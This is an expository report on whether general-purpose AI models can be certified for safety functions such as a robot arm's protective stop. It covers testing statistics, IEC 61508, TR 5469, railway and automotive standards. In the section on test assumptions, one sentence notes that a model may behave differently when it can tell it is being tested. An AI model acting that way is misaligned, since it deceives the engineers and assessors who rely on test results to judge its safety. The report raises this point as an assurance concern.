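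Testing would take too long to demonstrate much lower failure rates. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers an aircraft system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, the mean time to failure is about ten billion hours, so a single failure would take, on average, more than 1.1 million years to appear with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

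Finding and fixing bugs, then extrapolating the improvement, would still take too long, because the bugs that remain are the rare ones and each takes longer to find than the one before. Butler and Finelli tried this extrapolation on data from six experimental programs. In one, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as testers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the aircraft target once testers had removed 23 bugs, but finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

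The two NASA researchers allowed an exception for systems that seldom receive an input and can be tested much faster than they operate. With one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, testing would take 16 days instead of a million years. The robot arm has this advantage to a lesser degree. If people approach it five times an hour, 600 robot-years contain about 26 million approaches. A computer that needs ten seconds to simulate each approach and run the model on it would take about eight years to test them all. With 100 computers, which a large company can afford, it would take a month.

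Littlewood and Strigini (2011) acknowledge this change in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which looks back at their own paper on the limits of testing, published in the same year as Butler and Finelli's. Faster computers make very large simulated tests feasible, but the doubt is then about the test equipment and the "oracle", the means of deciding whether each answer was right. If a simulator never draws a person behind a sheet of plywood, even 26 million simulated approaches will not test that case.

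Littlewood and Strigini also say that how low a failure rate anyone can demonstrate depends on the system, the evidence and the money available. Their 1993 paper is often misread as setting a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. Observation alone cannot justify confidence in failure-free operation for much longer than the period observed. If an observer starts with no knowledge of the failure rate, software that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has about an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. To give even odds on a billion hours without failure, the observer would first have to watch the software run for a billion hours without failing.

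Engineers disagree about what to do with such results. According to Ladkin, many in aerospace avoid statistics because the records are seldom good enough, the assumptions are impractically precise and the methods invite misuse. Ladkin agrees with all three points but asks the audience to choose between two lifts in a mine shaft. The software in one has worked for fifteen years but lacks adequate documentation, while the other is making its first trip with new, perfectly documented software. Littlewood and Strigini add that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone puts a number on it. In workshop slides, Strigini (2025) argues that a formal argument has the advantage that it can expose a claim as outlandish while showing that a more modest one may be provable.

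### Counting evidence from development

The zero-failure bound uses only the test results. An engineer who also has good reasons to trust the way the software was built can include them with Bayesian statistics, which start from a belief about p and update it with each result. But nobody can defend a complete belief about every possible value of p, so conservative Bayesian methods require only part of one, often a single number, and assume the worst about the rest.

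Ladkin and Littlewood point to one such method, which combines a failure-free record with evidence that the software has no relevant faults at all. Let θ be the probability, before testing, that the function never fails. In the worst case, all of the remaining probability lies just above the acceptable limit p, because software there is unacceptable but has the best chance of surviving the tests. After n failure-free demands, the probability that the software is acceptable is then at least

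θ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ).

For a limit of 0.01 and a final probability of 95%, an engineer who starts with θ = 0.9 needs 75 demands. Starting with θ = 0.5 requires 293, almost the same as the plain bound, while θ = 0.1 requires 512 and θ = 0.01 requires 751. Strong evidence from development can therefore reduce the number of tests by three quarters, but with weak evidence the method requires more tests than the plain bound.

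According to Littlewood and Strigini, good development practice supports this kind of belief. Avoiding, removing and disproving bugs is evidence for what they call the probability of perfection, and does not directly support any particular failure rate above zero. A θ of 0.5 may be reasonable for a short program with a formal specification. It is hard to see how anyone could justify even 0.01 for the claim that a large model will never overlook a person, and a single observed miss would disprove that claim. The developer could make a weaker claim, such as "no more than one miss in a million approaches", for which the arithmetic is nearly the same. But that belief would still need support from evidence other than the tests, and the training records provide little.

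Testing cannot show failure rates as low as avionics require, so Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, looks for an alternative. According to Ladkin and Littlewood's summary, the method instead puts an upper limit on the expected number of accidents, taking into account outside protections that prevent an accident and the correction of each fault once it has caused a failure. Counting outside protections is promising for a general-purpose model, but relying on fault correction is doubtful, because retraining the model on one person it failed to detect may not cure the fault.

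### What the bound assumes

All of these numbers rest on conditions that a general-purpose model meets to very different degrees.

The tests must present the same mixture of situations as real use. IEC requires a similar mixture for operating experience, but Ladkin and Littlewood insist on an identical one. Their example is software with a hidden maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. If the old users never entered that combination and the new ones sometimes do, the software will fail in its new job, even if its use is otherwise identical. A model can have similar weaknesses that even its developer doesn't know about. Suppose that it misses everyone who crouches, and that one approach in 10,000 involves a crouching person. It then has a 74% chance of passing 2,995 tests, enough to support a claim that it fails at most once in 1,000 demands, and the claim is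 correct. But if the builder sells the robot to a factory where staff pick up parts from the floor and crouch on one approach in twenty, the model will fail on 5% of demands.

Hidden dependencies can also come from the surroundings. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite navigation signals. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. Similarly, a model might detect people in a test only because they all wore yellow vests.

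Annex D has a separate method that covers the inputs evenly instead of imitating real use. If a shutdown depends on two measurements, testing every combination in steps of 1% of each range takes 100², or 10,000, tests. A third measurement raises this to a million. In a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, each pixel is a measurement, so the method would take 100^10,000 tests and is useless for cameras.

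A model may also behave differently when it can tell it is being tested, which would make its test results a poor guide to its behaviour in use.

Independence between demands is easier to arrange. Ladkin and Littlewood accept software with an internal memory if it returns to a known initial state before the next demand. A robot builder can do this with a model by clearing its context, the text and images it has received, after each approach. An agent that keeps notes from one task to the next would not qualify, because one mistake in the notes may cause many failures. The builder also has to count approaches rather than frames, because successive frames show nearly the same scene, and a model that misses someone in one frame will probably miss them in the next. At five approaches an hour, 200 hours of video contain millions of frames but only 1,000 approaches. A thousand approaches without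 a miss support a limit of 0.003 per approach, far above the one in nine million that the robot arm needs.

Ladkin and Littlewood also restrict their mathematics to deterministic programs, which excludes models that choose outputs partly by chance. The bound can still hold for these models. If an image leads to a miss on 10% of runs, it contributes a tenth of its frequency to p. The draws have to be independent, and the tests need many different scenes, since a thousand runs on one image provide evidence only about that image.

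Someone also has to notice every failure. If the model fails to detect a person who walks past the arm unharmed, nothing unusual will appear in the log. If the builder notices only half of the dangerous failures, a clean record has to be twice as long to support the same claim. If the builder notices one in ten, it has to be ten times as long, which for the robot arm means 6,000 robot-years. Human labellers or a second model can check the answers, but they may overlook the same half-hidden person. Other protections can also hide failures. For instance, a worker may press the emergency stop before the model would have failed to detect them.

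The model version must stay the same throughout. A builder who holds the weights can ensure this, which makes seven months on 1,000 robots a realistic plan. If the model runs on a provider's server, any update during those months resets the count to zero. Correcting the builder's instructions to the model also resets it, because those instructions influence the model's answers as much as a line of code would.

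### Why everyday use does not count

Popular general-purpose models answer an enormous number of requests, and a supplier might offer that history as evidence under route 2S, the proven-in-use route. But the history contains hardly any demands relevant to the robot's stop function, so n in the formula is close to zero. Writing a billion letters and summaries doesn't show how a model responds when a person approaches a robot arm. Users also ask models what is in their photographs, but results on holiday pictures are poor evidence of how a model would handle images from a fixed camera above a workbench.

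The history also includes failures. People find mistakes in these models' output every day, and nobody records how many they miss. Analog Devices describes similar weaknesses in the records for ordinary products, where users do not report failures with minor consequences and a glitch may vanish before anyone can reproduce it. A chat service's records have both weaknesses, and the provider may have changed the model several times during the period they cover.

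Even careful logs can be weak evidence that software will be reliable in a new use. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, considers a client who has 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system and wants to use it at SIL 3. The system keeps an internal state while it runs, so its hours are not independent trials. A trial is more plausibly a complete run from start-up to shutdown, including every input in between. Hardly any such run occurs twice, so Ladkin considers it close to infeasible to show that the new use will match the old.

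A robot builder can collect much better evidence by running the model in the background. The certified scanner stops the arm, while the frozen model monitors the same bench and records when it would have stopped the arm. Each time a person approaches, the model faces a real demand, and the scanner provides an independent check. After 600 robot-years without a miss, the builder would have a serious statistical argument for that model with that camera in that kind of workplace. The argument would still depend on the scanner detecting anyone the model missed.

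### How consistently models repeat a task

Published measurements of general-purpose models are far from this scale. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent one request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight language model. Even with random sampling switched off, the model gave 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words), after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens and eight as New York City. They differed because the server processes requests in groups of varying size, and the size of the group slightly changes how it rounds its sums. When the team rewrote the software that does the arithmetic, all 1,000 answers were the same.

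Both birthplaces are correct, so these variations did no harm. But when a model runs on a shared server, its answer to a safety-critical question could depend on how heavily other customers are using that server, which is the kind of hidden influence that the jammer revealed. A builder can remove this influence by running the model on dedicated hardware.

A model can be consistent and still wrong, for example if it misses the crouching person on every run. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), by Stephan Rabanser, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, therefore uses twelve measures, which cover consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, the predictability of failures and the severity of errors. The team tested 14 models on two sets of agent tasks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Newer models may do better,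 but tests of this kind repeat each task too few times to show that a model meets a SIL. Five successful repeats of a task support only the claim that the failure probability is below 45%. An agent that fails on one run in ten, at the edge of the SIL 1 band, would still complete eight runs in a row 43% of the time.

### SIL 1 takes few tests

For a function that rarely has to act, showing that a model meets even the strict end of SIL 1 takes only about 300 failure-free demands. If staging each approach to the robot takes five minutes, the test takes 25 hours. For a function in high demand, the lax end of SIL 1 takes 300,000 hours of failure-free operation, which 100 robots running continuously can complete in about four months. A good vision model might well pass, so the statistics alone do not exclude a general-purpose model from SIL 1.

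Passing would not be enough, however. Ladkin notes that IEC 61508 sets no explicit numerical target for software, and testing with realistic random inputs is one technique among many. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard recommends this technique in general and highly recommends it for validation at SIL 4, where a convincing result is hardest to obtain. After 300 tests without a failure, an assessor would still ask for the specification, the design description and the evidence about unneeded functions that route 3S requires. The supplier of a general-purpose model has little to offer on the last two.

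## What do industrial and railway standards say about machine learning?

An assessor who accepted the test results would still consult the tables at the back of IEC 61508-3 (current edition, 2010), which grade techniques for safety-related software at every SIL. One entry in the software architecture table concerns artificial intelligence (AI). Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, report that it is graded "not recommended" at SIL 2, SIL 3 and SIL 4. Milburn and Erskine (2019) report that IEC makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1.

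### What "not recommended" obliges a developer to do

Developers may still use a technique with this grade if they justify it. According to Omron's reprint of IEC's answers on the hardware part of the standard, they must give a detailed rationale if they omit a highly recommended technique or use one that is "positively not recommended". For software, they write the rationale during safety planning and must agree it with the assessor.

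The rationale has to show that the software still has the qualities the recommended techniques are meant to produce. Analog Devices' *Can AI Code Be Safe?* lists 16 such qualities, including completeness, predictability, repeatability, freedom from interference, and simplicity and understandability. A robot builder could make a frozen general-purpose model repeatable, but would have trouble arguing that it is simple.

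The developer might also argue that the entry does not apply. Its full name is "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", and part 7 of the standard describes a program that forecasts and corrects faults elsewhere in the system, using rules that "might be derived directly from the specifications". That description fits the hand-written expert systems of earlier decades much better than a trained network. Braband, of the train maker Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe, of the inspection body TÜV Rheinland, think IEC was objecting to control systems that respond to their own faults in unpredictable ways. The neighbouring entry, on software that reconfigures itself while running, is also "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards. They do not think the objection covers a network that performs the safety function from the start, because such a network is not reacting to a fault.

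If they are right, the developer no longer has to justify using a discouraged technique, but the tables contain no techniques for training a network. Braband and Schäbe therefore propose treating a network's wrong answers as random failures and reserving part of the permitted dangerous failure rate for them. For the robot arm, reserving half of the permitted 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour for the model would double the failure-free experience it needs, from 600 to 1,200 robot-years.

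They also want the assessor to examine the model's mathematics, and demonstrate this on a deliberately simple classifier. It sorts objects into "left" and "right" using one measurement, which follows a normal distribution in each group. An object from the left group ends up on the wrong side of the threshold z with probability

1 − Φ((z − m) / σ),

where m is the group's mean, σ its standard deviation and Φ the standard normal distribution function. If the threshold is five standard deviations from the mean, this happens to about one object in 3.5 million. But the classifier has to learn m and σ from a sample. If the sample makes σ look a fifth smaller than it is, the threshold is really only four standard deviations away, and the error rises to one in 32,000. Very low failure rates depend on the tails of a distribution, where small mistakes in training matter most. The two engineers call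 the example academic because it assumes that the true distribution is known. Nobody has such a formula for camera images of people near a robot.

The older European standard for railway control software, EN 50128, had an entry with the same name but graded it more strictly, as "not recommended" at all four SILs. A developer who used a technique with that grade had to explain the decision, according to AdaCore's *CENELEC EN 50128*.

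### Technology classes in TR 5469

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and IEC addressed machine learning directly in January 2024, when they published the technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024). The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the same text unchanged as a national standard, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A technical report offers information rather than requirements, so nobody can certify a product to it. TR 5469 still matters for certification because the group that wrote it worked with the team that maintains IEC 61508, according to Egawa and Mariani's *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (2022).

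TR 5469 covers AI inside a safety function, AI-controlled equipment that a conventional safety function protects, and AI that helps to develop safety functions. These are the three roles a general-purpose model could have at the robot arm. The scheme classifies each use by technology class and by usage level. The technology class is a grade for how far an AI technology can meet existing functional-safety standards:

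- **Class I:** engineers can develop and review the technology using existing functional-safety standards.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not fully sufficient, but engineers can identify extra requirements, methods and techniques that achieve the necessary risk reduction.
- **Class III:** engineers cannot develop and review the technology using existing standards, and find it "not possible to satisfy the set of identified properties" with related methods and techniques.

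The "properties" are the qualities that an application needs, such as robustness or verifiability, and engineers select them for each application. The class therefore depends on the use as well as the technology, so the same model could be in class II for one job and class III for another. Different parts of one system can also be in different classes. The C++ libraries that do a neural network's arithmetic are class I, while TR 5469 describes deep-learning models as more likely to be class II or III. A simple model whose parameters an engineer set by hand can be class I, and so can a trained one if engineers can extract and check what it learned.

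Whether a technology belongs in class III also depends on the state of knowledge. TR 5469 reports that no adequate methods were known for these technologies "at the time of publication", so a new verification method could move a technology into class II without any change to the technology. The report is not entirely consistent about class III, because its section on statistical evaluation allows engineers to consider statistics when they justify class II and class III technologies, while its main table offers no methods for class III.

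### Usage levels

The usage level describes what the AI does. The definitions below follow ISO/IEC, with examples for the robot arm.

| Usage level | Where the AI is used | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety-related system, where it can make decisions automatically | A model commands the stop |
| A2 | In the safety-related system, but without making such decisions | A model checks whether the scanner's lens is dirty |
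| B1 | Only in development, where automated decision-making is possible | A model writes the code of the stop function |
| B2 | Only in development, without automated decision-making | A model suggests extra test cases to an engineer |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with a possible indirect effect on it | A model drives the arm and so affects how often it has to stop |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A model on a separate computer writes shift reports |

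Engineers can apply the risk-reduction concepts of existing standards to class I technology at every level. At level D they can apply them to any class, because the AI cannot affect the safety function. At levels A1 to C, class II technology needs an additional set of requirements, and no adequate set is known for class III. The AI may continue learning in operation only at level D.

### The three-stage realisation principle

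For class II, engineers work out the additional requirements by dividing the AI system into three stages: acquiring data, inducing knowledge from the data and from human expertise (the stage that includes training), and processing inputs to generate outputs. At each stage, they choose the desirable properties, divide them into topics, find methods for each topic and set acceptance criteria. The criteria support an overall argument, for instance in a safety case, that the remaining risk is acceptable.

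One of the two worked examples in TR 5469 is a car's camera system. A desirable property at the training stage is "specifiability", which includes how people label the images. TR 5469 gives an example of a labelling policy in which two people independently mark the lane boundaries in every image, pixel by pixel, and a third person marks a random 10% again.

The other example is very similar to the robot arm. A mobile robot carries materials around a warehouse, and its protective stop depends on cameras. A neural network turns the pictures into a depth image, which gives the distance to each point. Conventional software uses this to build a three-dimensional view, checks whether anything is too close and, if so, stops the motor. The network is at usage level A1, and TR 5469 puts it in class II.

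The depth network's narrow task makes that classification easier to defend. TR 5469 states elsewhere that detecting people is hard to specify completely, but existing standards for safety sensors divide the task into measurable requirements, such as a certain number of pixels returning a value within a stated tolerance. Engineers can test a depth network against such requirements, and ordinary code still handles the decision to stop.

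The example contains no SIL or failure rate, so it does not show that such a network could reach SIL 2. For deciding when verification is complete, it lists test plans and stopping criteria fixed in advance, but the developer chooses the criteria.

For moderately demanding applications, an annex recommends that test data cover every pair of values across important attributes. Suppose a builder describes each scene by ten attributes, such as posture, clothing and lighting, with four possible values each. There are 1,048,576 combinations, but a few dozen well-chosen scenes can include every pair of values. The most demanding applications may need every combination of three. This approach makes testing manageable, but it doesn't cover attributes that nobody thought to include.

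### Where a general-purpose model fits

If the model performs the stop, the usage level is clearly A1. The class is debatable, and TR 5469 does not classify general-purpose models. The argument for class II is that the warehouse robot also relies on a deep neural network. A builder might use a general-purpose model only to estimate distances, in which case most of the warehouse analysis would still apply.

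The data stage would still be a problem, because another company collected the training data for no particular use, and the builder may not be able to examine it. TR 5469 also describes the retraining problem mentioned earlier, that data added to reduce one risk can affect the measures against others. An annex reinterprets IEC 61508's limits on the size of software modules as limits on a network's nodes, connections or layers, which hardly suits a model with billions of weights. If the builder asks the model whether someone is too close, there is also no distance measurement to compare with a sensor standard. On this evidence, a general-purpose model that judges the danger directly seems to belong in class III for now, though an assessor could disagree. Even in class II, the builder would still have to find adequate methods and show that they work.

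If the model drives the arm while another system stops it, the class matters less than the choice between usage levels C and D. ISO/IEC's example of level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act, which can greatly affect risk. If an AI controller made the chemical plant described earlier go wrong once a year instead of once every five years, the safety function's permitted failure probability would fall from 0.0005 to 0.0001, the strictest end of SIL 3.

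The robot arm has an hourly target instead, so the builder can assume that someone may be within reach at any moment and design the stop function for that. More frequent approaches then do not change the requirement, and the builder has a good case for level D as long as the model cannot interfere with the stop function or drive the arm faster than the stopping distance allows. Without such a case, the model is at level C even though it does not perform the safety function, and TR 5469 has no method for class III at that level.

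Engineers already depart from the literal wording. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) presents an AI system that advises operators while a ship takes on compressed hydrogen. After a leak, it estimates the leakage rate and forecasts how the gas will spread. An independent emergency shutdown acts when the gas reaches a flammable concentration, whatever the forecast. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin assign the AI to level D because it is not part of the shutdown function. But the AI is meant to help operators act early enough to avoid a shutdown, which changes how often the shutdown system has to act. This almost exactly matches the published example of level C. A missing forecast could also mislead operators who have come to expect a warning.

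A model that helps write the stop function is at level B1 or B2, depending on how much it decides by itself. The term "automated decision-making" is vague because it could refer to the model or to the software the model helps produce. Separate rules for support tools also apply to this role.

### The third edition of IEC 61508

IEC has included the technology classes in the draft third edition. According to the scope of the draft first part, IEC intends the standard to apply to class I software, and to class II software in combination with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440. The scope does not mention class III. The draft does not forbid class III technology, but it gives a developer no basis for claiming that a class III model conforms.

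According to a note, the SIL concept can also apply to hardware that runs software of any of the three classes. A supplier could therefore offer a computer suitable for SIL 2 functions and run a class III model on it. The SIL 2 claim would cover faults in the computer, such as a failed memory chip, but would provide no evidence about the model's answers.

The circulated scope of the third part, on software, is different. IEC writes that the part applies to class I, then adds "software technology class II and III" after a semicolon, without a verb. Read literally, this means the part applies to all three classes. However, the drafters may have meant to exclude classes II and III and lost some words, or they may have added the classes without mentioning TS 22440. The two parts also give different clause numbers for the definitions of the classes, which suggests that IEC revised one without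 updating the other. The first part is the more reliable guide because it sets the general requirements and its sentence is complete.

The final wording may resolve this, but IEC had not published it by early December 2026. Until IEC publishes it, the 2010 table applies, including the entry on AI and fault correction, which TR 5469 describes as under review.

TS 22440 is not finished either. According to the British standards body BSI, a joint working group of specialists in AI and functional safety is writing it, and it covers the same three uses of AI as TR 5469. The comment period for the third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026. In October, Flehmig and colleagues still described the specification as a committee draft and found no standard on the subject. If the new IEC 61508 appears first, developers of class II software must wait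 for the additional requirements before they can claim to meet both.

### Railway software

Railway standards are more restrictive. In 2023 the European electrotechnical standards body CENELEC replaced EN 50128 and a separate standard for software on trains with EN 50716, *Railway Applications*. The entry in the new standard's architecture table is now called "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning", so developers can no longer argue that the entry covers only fault correction. CENELEC makes no recommendation at "basic integrity", the grade below SIL 1.

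The software company Critical Software says the table prohibits AI and machine learning in the software architecture for SIL 1 to SIL 4. This is probably too strong, because "not recommended" in railway tables has meant that the developer must justify the choice. The difference may be small in practice, since a justification would have to address problems that CENELEC considers unsolved.

CENELEC describes those problems in a draft amendment from April 2026, iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*. Under EN 50716, developers break a system's requirements down into software requirements, then into an architecture and components, and check each step against the one before. They cannot trace a requirement into a trained machine learning model in this way. The training data are also likely to represent the possible inputs incompletely, which makes it difficult to show how much the tests have covered.

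The amendment lists four challenges that CENELEC is not confident anyone can solve with existing techniques or with those under development:

- making the training data sufficiently complete and accurate
- verifying trained software whose structure engineers cannot analyse
- confirming that the model learned the right function
- dealing with adversarial attacks and with models that rely on correlations instead of causes

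The third is particularly awkward for general-purpose models, because developers value them for handling cases that nobody defined beforehand.

If a trained model performs a function with a SIL, developers must apply EN 50716 to the training algorithm, the platform that runs the trained model, and the program that defines the model. They also need measures for the training process and the trained model, but the draft does not supply these measures.

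The amendment introduces no new technical requirements and leaves the table's grades unchanged. CENELEC explains that standards for AI in safety-critical fields are still too immature to justify less restrictive rules. The draft clarifies that the table is for the architecture of run-time functions, meaning software that operates in the train or signalling system, and does not directly apply to support tools. Large language models appear in the draft only in connection with development work, such as writing code or test cases. The enquiry on the draft closed on 26 June 2026, and iTeh Standards lists April 2027 as the publication date.

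A railway company may still have a legal route to approval that does not depend on the table. EPSF's *Artificial intelligence* (2023), a discussion note from the French railway safety authority, describes three ways to show that a risk is acceptable under EU law: following recognised rules, comparing the system with a similar one already in use, or assessing the risk explicitly, which applicants do for new technology that has no established rules. EPSF, which acknowledges that it has no expertise in machine learning, would judge the safety of the whole system rather than the model alone. It would expect the part containing the model to be certifiable, reproducible in operation and auditable after an incident. EPSF also considers proof that the training was sound to be crucial, and this is difficult to provide for a company that bought a finished general-purpose model.

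If a failure could directly cause a catastrophic accident, the EU objective is one failure per billion hours. By the rule from the previous section, 1,000 trains would have to run day and night for about 340 years without a failure to show this with 95% confidence. EPSF points out that an applicant may use a less strict target after showing that this target maintains the country's existing level of safety. For a model that reads trackside signals, the existing level includes the mistakes of human drivers, who pass red signals far more often than once in a billion hours.

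## Which learned components have car, aircraft and medical regulators accepted?

Carmakers have been more willing than railway companies to use neural networks for safety functions. Many cars already brake when a neural network detects a pedestrian in a camera image, even though ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, was written for conventional software. The industry has since added two standards that deal with such networks. Certification bodies have begun to issue certificates under them, but most of these certificates don't cover the trained network itself.

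### What ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 add

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a processor that crashes or a program with a bug. But an emergency braking system can also fail to brake when nothing has malfunctioned, for instance because low sun washes out the camera image and the network doesn't recognise the pedestrian. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers this kind of hazard, but has no equivalent of the ASILs in ISO 26262. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the University of Warwick and the driving-software company Wayve, attributes such hazards to limits in perception, decision-making or the specification. Developers look for the conditions that trigger these failures, reduce the effects of the failures, and search for triggering conditions nobody has thought of.

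Under IEC 61508, the bug and the missed pedestrian would both be systematic failures. Car engineers separate them because they need different remedies. A programmer can find and remove a bug, but a network that is weak in low sun misses some fraction of pedestrians, and more training data may reduce that fraction without bringing it to zero.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) adapts clauses of ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions of AI systems and builds on ISO 21448 to cover insufficient performance. It also applies to AI that ISO 21448 leaves out, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve its own performance. In the abstract, ISO lists the trained model itself as one of the elements in scope. Developers have to derive safety requirements for the AI system, specify and check the datasets, test the model, analyse its errors and monitor it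 in vehicles on the road. If they retrain the model, they have to consider validation and approval again.

ISO does not state how well a model has to perform, because it considers AI applications too varied, and the technology too quick to change, for detailed requirements on reaching an acceptably low risk. Each project therefore writes its own assurance argument, in effect a safety case for the AI part of the vehicle. ISO also covers machine learning in general, without detailing particular methods such as deep neural networks.

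The assessor then has fewer ways to check the argument. In the talk *AI & Safety in Automotive Applications*, O'Brien (2025), a safety engineer at exida, lists seven conventional software checks that do not apply directly to typical AI models, including requirements tracing, code coverage, static code analysis and unit tests. Testing the finished model from the outside still works, and ISO/PAS 8800 relies on statistical tests to show that a learned model meets its performance requirements.

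One technique in the talk, from O'Brien's own research, predicts how often a network will fail in a new environment. Engineers sort the test results by context x, such as the weather or the time of day, and measure the failure rate λ(x) in each context. They then weight each rate by p(x), the share of situations in the new environment that have this context:

λ = Σ λ(x) × p(x)

Suppose a network misses one pedestrian in 10,000 in ordinary conditions and one in 100 on rainy nights. It would miss about one pedestrian in 5,000 in a town where 1% of encounters happen on rainy nights, and one in 480, about ten times as many, in a town where 20% do. A robot builder could use the same calculation to estimate the risk in a factory where people often crouch, but only if the engineers had recorded posture during the tests.

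According to O'Brien, companies and assessors have not yet agreed on how to show that the risk from AI is acceptably low. In June 2026, ISO started work on a technical report with more concrete guidance, DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026).

### What the road certificates cover

The first certificates under ISO/PAS 8800 covered development processes. According to SGS's *Geely Auto Secures AI Safety Process Certification under ISO/PAS 8800:2024* (2025), the Chinese carmaker Geely was the first manufacturer to receive one, after SGS-TÜV Saar audited its new safety process several times. A year later, TÜV Rheinland (2026) issued its first such certificate, for the management processes of a development centre at Dongfeng, another Chinese carmaker. These certificates are evidence that a company has an orderly way of specifying data, testing models and reacting to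 problems. A company with a good process can still train a poor network, and the certificates do not evaluate individual networks.

Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems, has a certificate for how it develops automatic emergency braking. Gasgoo's *Mobileye Receives TÜV SÜD's First AEB Development and Testing Certificate* (2026) reports that TÜV SÜD confirmed on 22 October 2026 that this process complies with ISO 21448. In March 2026, TÜV SÜD also gave Mobileye a formal recommendation for its safety management system for Level 4 vehicles, which drive themselves under set conditions without a human ready to take over. Both results again concern the company's processes.

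Other certificates cover the equipment that runs the network. NVIDIA (2025) lists ASIL D certificates from TÜV SÜD for its development process and for its vehicle operating system, DriveOS 6.0. Brook-Jones (2023) reports in *aiMotive's aiWare4 Neural Processing Unit achieves ASIL B certification* that TÜV Nord assessed a processor design for neural networks. As with a SIL 2 computer that runs a class III model, these certificates provide no evidence about the network's answers.

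The closest case to a certified neural network in cars comes from Helm.ai, a maker of driving software. In June 2025, the company reported in *Helm.ai Announces Level 3 Urban Perception System with ISO 26262 Components* that UL Solutions had certified "components" of its perception system to ASIL B(D), meaning each meets level B while carrying part of a requirement rated D. Like Red Hat's version of Linux, the components are safety elements out of context, so a carmaker has to follow a safety manual when installing them. The complete system locates objects in three dimensions, labels the whole camera image and combines several cameras into an overhead view. Helm.ai trains it largely without human labels. The certificate applies to Level 2+ vehicles, in which the driver must keep watching the road.

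Helm.ai does not specify in its announcement whether the certified components include the trained networks or only the software around them, and it gives no model size or test results. If UL Solutions assessed the weights at ASIL B, its reasoning would be useful to anyone who wants to certify a larger model.

### Approving the whole driving system

Regulators of self-driving vehicles can approve learned models without giving them an integrity level. They look at the complete driving system and ask the manufacturer for a safety case. UL 4600, an American standard first issued in 2020, helped establish this approach. It lists hazards and common oversights that the safety case must address, covering machine learning as well as sensors, maintenance and the behaviour of other road users. It doesn't set a maximum failure rate or a pass mark for road tests. An independent assessor checks whether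 the safety case's argument is complete and the evidence supports it.

UN vehicle regulators adopted a similar approach on 24 June 2026, in what The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous vehicles. Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system that covers the driving system's whole life, and must show that their test environments, including simulators, are credible (UN News, 2026). They must also test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, according to *ADS* (2026), a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. The safety case must show that the system can perform the entire driving task, and manufacturers must keep monitoring vehicles after selling them.

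The rules take two legal forms, a global technical regulation and a parallel regulation for type approval. The type-approval regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Sources differ on the starting date, perhaps because of the two forms. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* puts it about a month after adoption, and The Straits Times puts it in January 2027.

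An ASIL applies to one safety goal, such as braking when something blocks the lane, and carmakers pass it down to the components that the goal depends on. If one of those components is a network, it would need the evidence its ASIL requires. Under the UN rules, the manufacturer instead argues that the complete vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. That argument can combine evidence about the network with evidence about a low top speed or a second type of sensor. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told UN regulators in March 2026 that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, likewise contrasts the safety case with a single performance figure.

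The UN rules for automated vehicles leave room for very large models. Siddartha Khastgir, a Warwick engineer quoted in University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), calls them technology neutral. Khastgir also worked with Chen and other researchers on a safety-case template for end-to-end driving, in which one AI system does the work that engineers used to divide among many programs. They consider it difficult to justify such a system by standards alone, because validated standards for it are lacking.

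The template divides the argument into three phases: writing the requirements, verifying the system, and operating it after release. In each phase, engineers look for weaknesses in the people, machines, methods, materials, measurements and environment involved. They must also list "defeaters", reasons a claim might be false, and either refute each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk. For example, the test routes might have contained hardly any snow. Chen and colleagues applied the template to end-to-end driving, but this was a case study, not a vehicle approval.

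A safety case gives regulators more freedom than a table of integrity levels, and two authorities may disagree about how much evidence is enough. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) shows that UN experts were still drafting common guidance for a meeting in September 2026. An approval covers the model in one vehicle with particular sensors, speeds and roads, so it would be of little use to the builder of the robot arm, even if the builder wanted to use the same model.

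### Sensors that detect people

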